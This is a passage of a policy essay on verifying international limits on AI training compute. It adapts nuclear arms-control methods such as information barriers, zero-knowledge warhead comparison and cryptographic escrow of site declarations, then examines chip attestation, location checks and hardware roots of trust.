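2. Detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming from the plutonium.
3. A simple computer with no hard drive analyzes the readings, holding secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
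4. The computer tests whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons), and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
5. The inspector sees yes or no for each test.
6. If anyone breaks into the equipment, a separate security device cuts the power and the data disappear.

The host fears that such a machine will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged its lights. The designers therefore gave it an open mode, in which inspectors can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The measuring equipment gets no signal showing which mode is on, so it has no cue to give correct readings only when inspectors can check them. The test is still imperfect because the unclassified samples may be quite unlike the weapon material.

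Secrecy also made the machine hard to repair. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where the barrier hid the cause. Langner and colleagues suggested showing the host error codes on a private display, behind another barrier so that the inspector would know the host was not tampering.

By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement, according to Shea. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and the initiative ended in 2002 without verifying any weapon material. Its working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying such material.

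The work continued anyway, and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built the full system. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day trial there in June 2009. The plutonium was in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere, followed events by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over unpredictable objects each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, for the operators to show on camera, and telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave.

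The lights were correct for every sample, including a 3.5 kg plutonium source, which passed all three tests, and a decoy that gave off neutrons but contained no plutonium. When the operators opened a door in secure mode or cut the power, the system shut down as designed.

The trial was less demanding in two respects. The "classified" item was an unclassified canister whose identifying groove the operators had filled in. The laboratories had also made a source with 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list a measurement of it. Yes-or-no answers are least reliable for borderline items, and the same is true when certifying a speed-up in AI research.

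American experts had already tested an information barrier by measuring a classified plutonium item in front of a Russian delegation, as *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes.

Britain and Norway designed a barrier together, using standard electronic parts and batteries. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners could not use any secret design information. Their device checks only the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. They tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The partners still did not know how to interpret a result from an unknown object outside the laboratory.

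### Comparing warheads without measuring their design

An information barrier still records the secret before hiding it. It also helps a host who wants to cheat, because once the parties fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly which deceptions will pass (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, 2012).

Their alternative adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the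 totals match, Bob can be confident that the bags matched too, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from them.

In the warhead version, detectors count neutrons that pass through an object. The 2014 paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, by the same three researchers, used calculations to show that this could reveal missing material without recording the design. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the opposite of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. If N_ref is the count expected through the genuine warhead and N_item the count through the inspected one, the detector ends up with

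(N_max − N_ref) + N_item

When the two objects are identical, the total is N_max, the count the detector would show with nothing in the way. The inspector sees a flat image with random noise and learns nothing about the warhead.

A dishonest host could present a fake warhead with a false preload made to match it. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the inspected one. With two objects, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in a single round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds, since the host's chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 32.

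Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the argument to n objects. Let β be the highest chance that a mismatch passes the test. If all the objects except the reference are fakes, the host's chance of escaping in one round is at most

1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent, and repeating the test lowers it. The secrecy also depends on the host's honesty, because if the host cheats, the mismatch leaves a visible pattern that could reveal something about the design.

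Philippe and colleagues then tested the method on blocks of aluminum and steel. They measured a matching arrangement and four altered ones, using seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. The detectors contain a liquid in which neutrons form bubbles, so there are no electronics to hack. The matching arrangement gave a flat result near the expected total of 1,191 bubbles. Swapping left and right, adding a steel cube and removing one were easy to detect.

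Replacing one steel cube with aluminum was harder to detect. The test found a 0.013 probability that a difference that large would arise by chance, and Philippe and colleagues thought this result might call for more testing. A count of 1,191 has random noise of about 35, or 3 percent, so detecting smaller changes takes longer measurements.

Fast neutrons also have trouble distinguishing isotopes of the same element, so a cheat could substitute plutonium from an ordinary power reactor for weapons-grade plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object. The filter stays in place while the host swaps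 the reference object for the inspected one.

The experiment used molybdenum and tungsten as stand-ins for the two kinds of plutonium. When the reference object was 90 percent molybdenum, the test rejected objects that were 50 and 10 percent molybdenum after about five minutes of measurement each. A box designed to imitate a cylinder passed when viewed from the front but failed at 45 and 90 degrees. The host has to supply a new filter for each angle, because otherwise the inspector could compare the results and work out the object's shape.

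Neither experiment used a warhead. The method that Engel and Danagoulian tested would require the host to take the weapon apart first, because its explosives block most of the slower neutrons. Both methods also need one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. Engel and Danagoulian propose getting it through an unannounced visit to a missile base, since a missile on alert is unlikely to carry a fake. Inspectors and hosts would together pick a weapon at random and keep it under joint custody.

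Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that nobody can prove a warhead genuine without opening it, so governments have to accept some uncertainty. How much they accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

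### What carries over to AI

The zero-knowledge warhead test does not transfer to the claim "no training run above this size", because there is nothing suitable to compare a general-purpose computing cluster with. The test compares a warhead with a reference object, which works because warheads of one type share a design that stays the same for years. The same chips can train a dangerous model one week and run a shopping assistant the next, so comparing a cluster with another that has identical hardware would not reveal what it had been used for. The claim also covers everything a state has done with its chips, including work at sites the inspector has never visited.

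IAEA accounting is a better model, because a certifier could compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours accounted for. But chip-hours leave little behind except records, so an inspector couldn't measure them again, as one can with a plutonium stock when last year's accounts are in doubt. The state would have to lock those records as the work happens, before it has a reason to change them. Krawec thinks an AI hardware inventory modeled on the IAEA's lists is unlikely to be feasible soon, because no international body has the power to demand one.

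The information barrier is easier to apply to AI. Sealed equipment could read a data center's records, add up the computing behind each training run and show a green light if every total was below the threshold. An open mode would also be useful, because the certifier could run a harmless job of known size and check that the equipment counted it correctly. The difficulty is that the records come from the host's own machines and may be false before the equipment reads them, whereas plutonium emits radiation that the host cannot switch off.

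War on the Rocks proposes a further requirement, called filterability, that the inspected state be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed. The plutonium barrier came close to meeting it because it had almost no permanent memory and only a few one-way connections to check. An AI monitor would have to process far more data from a much more complicated machine, and its ability to do so without leaking information to a hostile state is still unproven.

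## Can a state declare its data centers without giving a rival a list of targets?

To add up a state's computing, a certifier has to know where that computing takes place. The certifier could ask the state for a complete list of its data centers, but a rival could use the same list to choose what to bomb.

American diplomats met a similar objection in 2018. In July, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked North Korea to declare its nuclear facilities, weapons, scientists and budgets, and its negotiators refused (Finnegan, *What could come out of Trump's 2nd summit*, 2019). In October, Kim Jong Un turned down a request for even part of the list. He reportedly said that without mutual trust the Americans would only call the list untrustworthy and demand another (Asia News Network, *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list*, 2018). A senior North Korean official cited American hostility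 as the reason when speaking to a South Korean presidential adviser, the International Business Times reported.

Neither man mentioned targets in these accounts, but outside specialists have offered that explanation. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who has visited North Korea's main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, argued in CISAC's *Why insisting on a North Korean nuclear declaration up front* that Kim would probably see a full declaration as "a targeting list for US military planners". *U.S., North Korea at Odds Over Talks* (Davenport, 2018) suggested that North Korea might fear the same thing, given loose talk of preventive strikes inside the Trump administration. The inference is reasonable, although a government that simply meant to keep its weapons would also have refused. *U.S. drops demand for full accounting of N. Korea nuclear program* (Lee, Kube and Alexander, 2019) reported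 that Washington had dropped the demand for the time being by February 2019.

### A sealed declaration

Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose a way around this deadlock in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The state would write a complete declaration at the start but hand over only a commitment to it, a short fingerprint that makes any later change detectable. It would then reveal the entries one at a time as diplomacy advances. The paper uses North Korea as an example.

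1. It lays a grid over its map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. North Korea has 151,200 such points.
2. For every point it writes an entry that describes the site there or records that there is none, and it adds a secret random number.
3. It puts each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find two texts that produce the same string.
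4. It joins the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same to the results, until a single string is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last string its root.
5. It gives the other side the root, which would fit on a piece of paper.

To open one entry, the state reveals the text, its random number and the neighboring string at each of the tree's 18 levels. The other side uses these to recompute the root. If the result matches, the entry was in the original declaration, and the other side has learned nothing about any other site. Without the secret random number, a rival could guess an entry's text, hash it, and compare the result with the strings it had received.

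Each entry also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving the number. An entry can also have layers, so the outer layer might give the type of site and its coordinates while the inventory stays sealed until just before a visit.

Two hostile governments may not trust the same hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each propose one and that they combine the two so that the result is secure if either one is. The concern is real, because researchers eventually produced two documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older hash function. A state that could do that could swap one version of an entry for another.

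The root shows only that a state has not changed its declaration. Someone still has to visit the sites to learn whether the declaration was true. Hecker recalls that North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon in 2008, but the talks collapsed before anyone had established whether the records were accurate. American officials told Lee and colleagues that a list would achieve little without rigorous verification, which Kim was unlikely to accept.

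### Applying it to data centers and chips

Philippe, Glaser and Felten wrote about nuclear weapons. The version for AI that follows is an illustration, not part of their proposal.

A data center's entry could have an outer layer with its coordinates and rough size, and an inner layer with the number and type of its chips. The map would have to extend beyond the state's borders, since a state can rent chips abroad. A worldwide grid of the same fineness has about 233 million points, which a computer can handle.

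Chips could have their own tree. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored the same idea as a way to confirm upper limits on warheads. For AI, each entry would hold one chip's serial number, model and site, and a tree for a million chips would need only 20 levels. Inspectors at a data center could open an entry and ask to see the chip, which would expose a state that had moved its chips somewhere secret. They could also pull a chip from a rack and ask for its entry, which would expose undeclared chips.

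Chips move more than missile silos because operators replace, resell and relocate them, so the state would have to make a new commitment every month or so. If each commitment includes a hash of the last, as Philippe and colleagues suggest for weapons, the state cannot later change its earlier records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops a related scheme in which each side can challenge the other's past commitments. Monthly snapshots would still miss a chip that spent three weeks at a secret site and returned before the next snapshot, unless the chip could report its location.

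### How many entries to open

Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose which sites to reveal, starting with those that everyone already knows about. Revealing those would do the country little harm, but it would be weak evidence about the rest of the list. Choosing the sites at random would give much better evidence.

Inspectors could not practically choose sites by drawing random points from the map alone, because nearly every point is empty. With 200 sites on the North Korean grid, they would find one in about 756 tries. The state would therefore also have to number its sites and commit to the numbered list. Each site's map entry would include its number, so that no site could be on the map but missing from the list. Both sides also need a draw that neither can rig. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute,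 suggests using publicly available random number generators for a similar task, choosing which missile silos a state should show to be empty.

Suppose the list has 200 entries, 10 of them are false, and inspectors open 20. The state gets away with it only if all 10 false entries are among the 180 that stay closed. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66 percent

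| Entries opened | Share of sites revealed | Chance of catching at least one of 10 false entries | Chance of catching a single false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 percent | 66 percent | 10 percent |
| 40 | 20 percent | 90 percent | 20 percent |
| 60 | 30 percent | 97 percent | 30 percent |

The last column is the worrying one for AI, because a state that wants to do one forbidden training run may need to lie about only one very large site. Inspectors would have to open 190 of the 200 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding that lie. Choosing large sites more often would not help much, since the state would have listed this one as small. Random opening therefore works well mainly against a state that falsifies many of its records.

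Each opening also reveals a site permanently, because a state cannot move a data center once someone learns where it is. At 20 new openings a quarter, 60 sites would be exposed within nine months. Permanent exposure matters less in disarmament, where the weapons sites are supposed to close and the declaration is supposed to become fully public eventually. An AI power would expect its data centers to keep running for years. If rivals used the escrow directly with each other, it would therefore only delay the handover of the target list.

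With a third-party certifier, the rival could hold only the root, while the certifier saw the opened entries and reported whether they were true. Since the rival would have the root from the beginning, the state could not give the certifier a different list later. The scheme's security would then depend on who the certifier was and whether the rival had an agent inside it.

### Sites that the state never declared

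If a state declares 200 data centers honestly and hides one more, inspectors could open every entry on the list and find nothing wrong. They can catch the hidden site only if somebody finds it by other means.

In August 2018, researchers using open sources publicly located what the United States suspected was a secret uranium enrichment plant at Kangson. According to Davenport, North Korea's state news agency dismissed talk of secret nuclear facilities as "a fiction" that same month. Nobody outside the country could settle the matter. If North Korea had already committed to a map, the United States could have sent it the coordinates of Kangson and asked it to open that entry.

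If the entry described an enrichment plant, North Korea would already have declared the site, and a visit could wait. If the entry recorded nothing there, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that the place was harmless. Philippe and colleagues expect the risk of exposure to push states to make a complete declaration from the start. I find this convincing for sites that a state expects its rival to discover, but the risk does little to deter a state from omitting a site it is confident it can hide.

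A rival could also use the challenges to spy. If it could ask about any coordinates, it might submit the location of every large warehouse in the country and build a target list from the replies. The agreement would need to cap the number of challenges, or have the answers go to the certifier instead of the rival. Governments also have a reason to limit their own challenges, because each one reveals to the other side what their satellites and agents have noticed.

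People who work at a hidden site could also reveal it, even if satellites had missed it. *Article X*, from If Anyone Builds It, is part of a draft treaty linked to MIRI, whose researchers want to halt the development of superintelligence. The article would protect anyone who reported concealed chips, undeclared data centers or falsified declarations in good faith, and would oblige governments to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection.

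### Inspections at short notice

The fullest proposal for visits to AI sites is also from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the declaration would have to cover many small companies and university laboratories as well as the giant sites. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

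Article X provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Any party can request one, but a majority of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the members of the inspection team. The team may tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

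Inspectors who give a day's notice would probably still find the chips, since a host could hardly remove tens of thousands of them overnight while officials searched every truck. But an operator can erase the records of what the chips had been doing in minutes. A challenge inspection could therefore show that an undeclared data center exists, but the certifier would need other evidence to show that a forbidden run took place there.

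The voting rule is a bigger weakness. Scher and colleagues would start their version of the Council with two members, the United States and China. A majority would require both votes, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory unless the accused state had to abstain. A larger council would remove this veto but would let more governments see the evidence.

The limit of 20 inspections a year would also matter if suspicions were vague. Suppose satellite images showed 100 buildings that could hold a secret cluster, and one of them did. Without better information, 20 inspections would have a 20 percent chance of finding it that year. But governments may be as reluctant to use their inspections as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were.

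### What secrecy about location still protects

Rivals mostly know where the largest AI sites are already, which limits what a state gains by hiding their coordinates. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, companies announce their biggest projects, and public rankings list the largest sites by power capacity. Under Article X, a state could decline to tell its rival where a data center was, but it could not camouflage the site or deliberately conceal anything else in a way that impedes monitoring by other states' satellites and intelligence services.

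Larger data centers are harder to hide because they need more power. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A site with 5,000 chips draws only 7 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary commercial data center.

A state might therefore spread a secret run across many small sites. With the chips assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 280 million chip-hours, so 20 hidden sites of 5,000 chips each would finish it in about four months. If each site had a 10 percent chance of exposure in that time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 stayed hidden would be only 12 percent. That chance would be higher if a single well-run security service protected them all, because the sites' risks of exposure would no longer be independent.

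So an escrow of locations does little to protect the giant sites and more to protect the small ones. It can also help hide which of the visible sites matters most, and a rival that attacked the wrong one would start a conflict without stopping the program.

A rival could learn from a certificate whether its own list of sites is complete, even if the certificate gives no locations. A government that has found 200 sites cannot be sure that a surprise attack would end the program, because there may be others. If a certificate then shows that the program has exactly 200 data centers, all of them declared, that government learns that it has found every one, and an attack looks more likely to succeed. The certificate should therefore leave out the exact number, which only the certifier needs, to draw its random sample.

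A missile strike requires only a data center's coordinates, but covert sabotage depends on details such as backup power and staff access. Satellite photographs don't fully show these details, but an inspector could learn them in an afternoon. A state worried about sabotage should therefore worry more about what happens during inspections than about the list of sites.

A declaration of sites and chips should leave out most of this detail. A certifier could get a trustworthy reading of total energy use from a sealed meter where power enters the site, without a diagram of the electrical system behind it. The state could then disclose the locations of its largest sites, which its rival already knows, and bargain only over what inspectors may see inside.

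## Can secure chips attest to compute use without exposing the work or the site?

Without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which studies how to verify AI agreements. An inspector at a data center could ask for the state's code and data, but no state would hand those over. The alternative is a chip that reports on its own use in a way that an outsider has reason to believe.

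AI chips can already sign reports about themselves, which lets a company rent computers without trusting their owner. A certifier would need something far beyond this, a trustworthy count of operations across a whole national program.

### How remote attestation works

Nvidia's H100 has the parts needed for the five-step procedure of remote attestation, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware.

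1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the public one.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its basic software, called firmware, and it will not run an altered version.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software and settings it has loaded. Engineers call this hash a measurement, and any change to the software changes it.
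4. The certifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together. Without the number, an operator could record an honest reply on Monday and send it again on Friday while running something else.
5. The certifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the agreed software.

If everything matches, a genuine chip was running the agreed software at that moment. The software could still misreport compute use, so both states would have to read its code beforehand. A state could also use one compliant chip to respond for a thousand others, so every chip in its sealed inventory should have to respond with its own key.

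Those keys are sensitive because anyone who collected the replies could count the state's chips. The replies should therefore go to the certifier and never to the rival.

### Counting operations and releasing only the answer

Ansari lists "total training compute did not exceed a threshold" among the claims that a secure enclave might one day prove. The following design, which nobody has built, illustrates how it could do so.

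Each server has an enclave that runs a counting program both states have read. The program collects operation counts from the AI chips and a fingerprint of the model at the start and end of every job. A central enclave adds up the computing that went into each model and compares the largest total with the limit, say 10^27 FLOP. It then signs a message containing only the result ("below the limit" or "not below the limit"), the date and the certifier's random number.

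The program records fingerprints because a state could split one long run into two. Suppose it trains a model for 6 × 10^26 operations, then starts a "new" job from the saved model for another 6 × 10^26. Each job is under the limit, but the finished model has used 1.2 × 10^27. The program can add the two jobs together because the fingerprint at the start of the second matches the one at the end of the first. If a job starts from a model whose fingerprint the program has never recorded, the model's history is unknown and the certifier has to investigate.

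A badly written program could also overcount. Suppose developers train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, make two copies, train each copy with another 2 × 10^26, and merge them. The true total is 9 × 10^26. A program that counted the original training once for each copy would add 7 × 10^26 twice, report 1.4 × 10^27, and refuse a certificate to an honest state.

Both governments must fix the limit in the code before it runs. If the relying state could choose a new limit for each question, it could use ten yes-or-no answers to narrow the total to one of 1,024 intervals.

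The harder problem is that the total includes only the chips that report. If a chip's counter can only go up, the work it does during a month offline will appear when it reconnects. But a chip that never connects adds nothing to the total. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 32,000 unreported chips could finish the forbidden run in a year.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Because chips go missing, attestation cannot replace the inventory or the search for undeclared sites.

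### What chips on sale today can prove

The industry calls running work inside enclaves confidential computing. A signed report from an H100 can establish that the chip is genuine and which firmware it started with, but it does not provide a reliable count of the operations the chip has performed since purchase.

The H100 has counters for operations, memory use, data traffic and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure computing, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and operators can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, but good enough for domestic regulation where companies cooperate.

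A frontier training run also uses thousands of chips, while Ansari, citing an earlier paper, reports that enclaves on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several. This may be out of date, because Nvidia had said it would probably add the feature in its next generation. But the certificate requires adding up months of work at many sites, which is a different task from protecting a group of chips while they work together.

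The Oxford group is more optimistic, but less so for more secret work. It says confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already support credible claims about low-sensitivity work on a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, it expects that a scalable system may take a few years of intense effort. A national program that a rival might attack clearly falls into the most sensitive category.

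The H100 has passed outside testing against FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process. Level 2 is the second of four levels and requires that physical tampering leave visible traces. The standard does not cover counting operations, and China has little reason to accept US government approval of an American chip.

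### Hardware built for verification

Because existing chips were not designed to attest to compute use, some engineers want to add a dedicated part. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All of the AI chip's instructions and data pass through it, so it can count operations without relying on the chip's own counters. It could also record hashes of the training data and help prove negative claims, such as that no job exceeded a certain size. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the FlexHEG wipes its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

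The designers recommend open-source security hardware for the second processor, so that both states could study the design. They are confident some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the AI chip.

Another design spreads about 10,000 security blocks across the chip itself, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that blocks this small lack room for defenses against electronic eavesdropping.

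Many of these designs can also enforce a limit. The small blocks stop the chip if nobody renews its allowance before it runs out. One licensing scheme would cut a chip to 1 percent of its performance once its license expired. A state that wants a certificate because it fears sabotage should refuse such features, since whoever controlled the licenses could halt its AI program. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, but a certificate only requires chips to report their use, not to limit it.

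Ansari rates how far these ideas are from use. A method rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | Rating in April 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Takes many people and cannot be continuous |
| Location from reply times, using software | Near-term | Special equipment might fake a location |
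| Remote attestation on commercial enclaves | Near-term | Not built to resist a state that owns the chips |
| Remote attestation that resists a state | Requires R&D | Physical attacks |
| Proving facts about a workload in an enclave | Requires R&D | Thousands of chips, and leaks through power use and timing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG records | Requires R&D | Nobody has made one or tested it against physical attack |

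These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and classified projects may be further along. Even so, unless the timetable is badly wrong, new hardware would arrive too late for a crisis in the next few years, though it could support a later agreement. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip methods, then 4 more years for the new chips to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. In the worked example of a compute band, a rival could be anywhere from a few weeks to 17 months from the threshold.

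### Reporting a chip's location

Location reports would help a certifier catch chips that move between monthly inventories. The cheapest method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes t, the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

from the server, where c is about 300 km per millisecond. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km. The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is near a server but never that it is far away. To show that a chip isn't in China, its owner has to show that it is near, say, Singapore. Several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites.

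The attestation could give only a coarse answer, such as "all declared chips are in the declared country". The start-up Lucid Computing markets this kind of yes-or-no attestation. But someone has to collect the reply times used to produce the answer, and with several servers those times show roughly where each cluster is and when it moves. A location accurate to within a few hundred kilometers is too imprecise for aiming a missile, but it would help a satellite analyst narrow the search. The small sites that a sealed declaration protects would lose the most protection.

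Governments currently want location checks for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. In late 2025 Nvidia introduced software called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as "opt-in". On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips (Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*). The software estimates location from reply times and other data sent by the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). So collecting location reports from a large fleet is practical, at least when the owners cooperate, but these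 reports don't establish how much training the chips have done.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported American AI chips. The Standard reports in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* that chipmakers would have to track where the chips are and tell the government if they suspect diversion. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose periodic audits instead of location signals, and objects that predictably scheduled audits would give smugglers time to move the chips.

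The bill was not yet law on 3 December 2026. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained it. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent.

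The chip industry and a sponsor of the bill disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. It later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

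Supporters and critics also disagree about security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says its preferred location check protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that compulsory location features would create new weaknesses in the chips. Either could be right about an ordinary company's data. For a state that fears sabotage, it matters most that the reports would go to an American company, and to the American government when the company suspected diversion. The bill also covers only chips outside the United States, so American data centers would not have to report. An agreement between rivals would need the same checks on both sides and a different recipient for the results.

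### Who made the chip?

Every step of attestation depends on the secret key and the company that installed it. Engineers call this the root of trust. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could forge reports, and one that signed dishonest firmware could make every chip miscount. The relying state would see valid signatures in both cases.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Chinese officials warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to a report carried by Vietnam Star. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. There is no public proof that the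 H20 had a hidden shutdown function, but Beijing had no easy way to check Nvidia's denial, and the Chip Security Act was already before Congress.

American power over the company has become more visible since then. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same month, President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and the board did so, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese official would therefore have to assume that Washington could ask Nvidia to forge an attestation, though none of this means that Nvidia would do it.

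By August 2026 Nvidia was earning almost nothing from selling chips to Chinese data centers, so its attestations would cover little of China's newest hardware. If China used Huawei chips instead, the United States would in turn have to rely on a root of trust made by a company under Chinese law. A treaty would therefore need two attestation systems, and each government would distrust the one it needed to check the other.

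The states could try to check the hardware itself by agreeing on a published design, taking apart randomly chosen finished chips and comparing their circuits with the design. If 1 percent of the chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. Recognizing the alteration would be harder. Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced in design, packaging or manufacturing the most serious threat from a state, because it would reach every chip in a production run. The first chip inspectors opened would then contain the flaw, but they could still miss it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the comparison of a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem.

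### When the inspected state owns the building

Commercial enclaves protect a customer's data from the cloud company's staff and from other customers. An inspected state is a far more capable opponent than either because it owns the chips, controls the building and may have laboratories that specialize in taking chips apart.

Academic researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial enclaves several times. In 2025 they did so against current Intel and AMD products, and in some cases obtained the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a machine's owner could produce a valid report for software the machine was not running. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a cloud business that controls access to its machines, but in arms control the state under inspection controls that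 access. Ansari quotes a warning from RAND, an American research organization, that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

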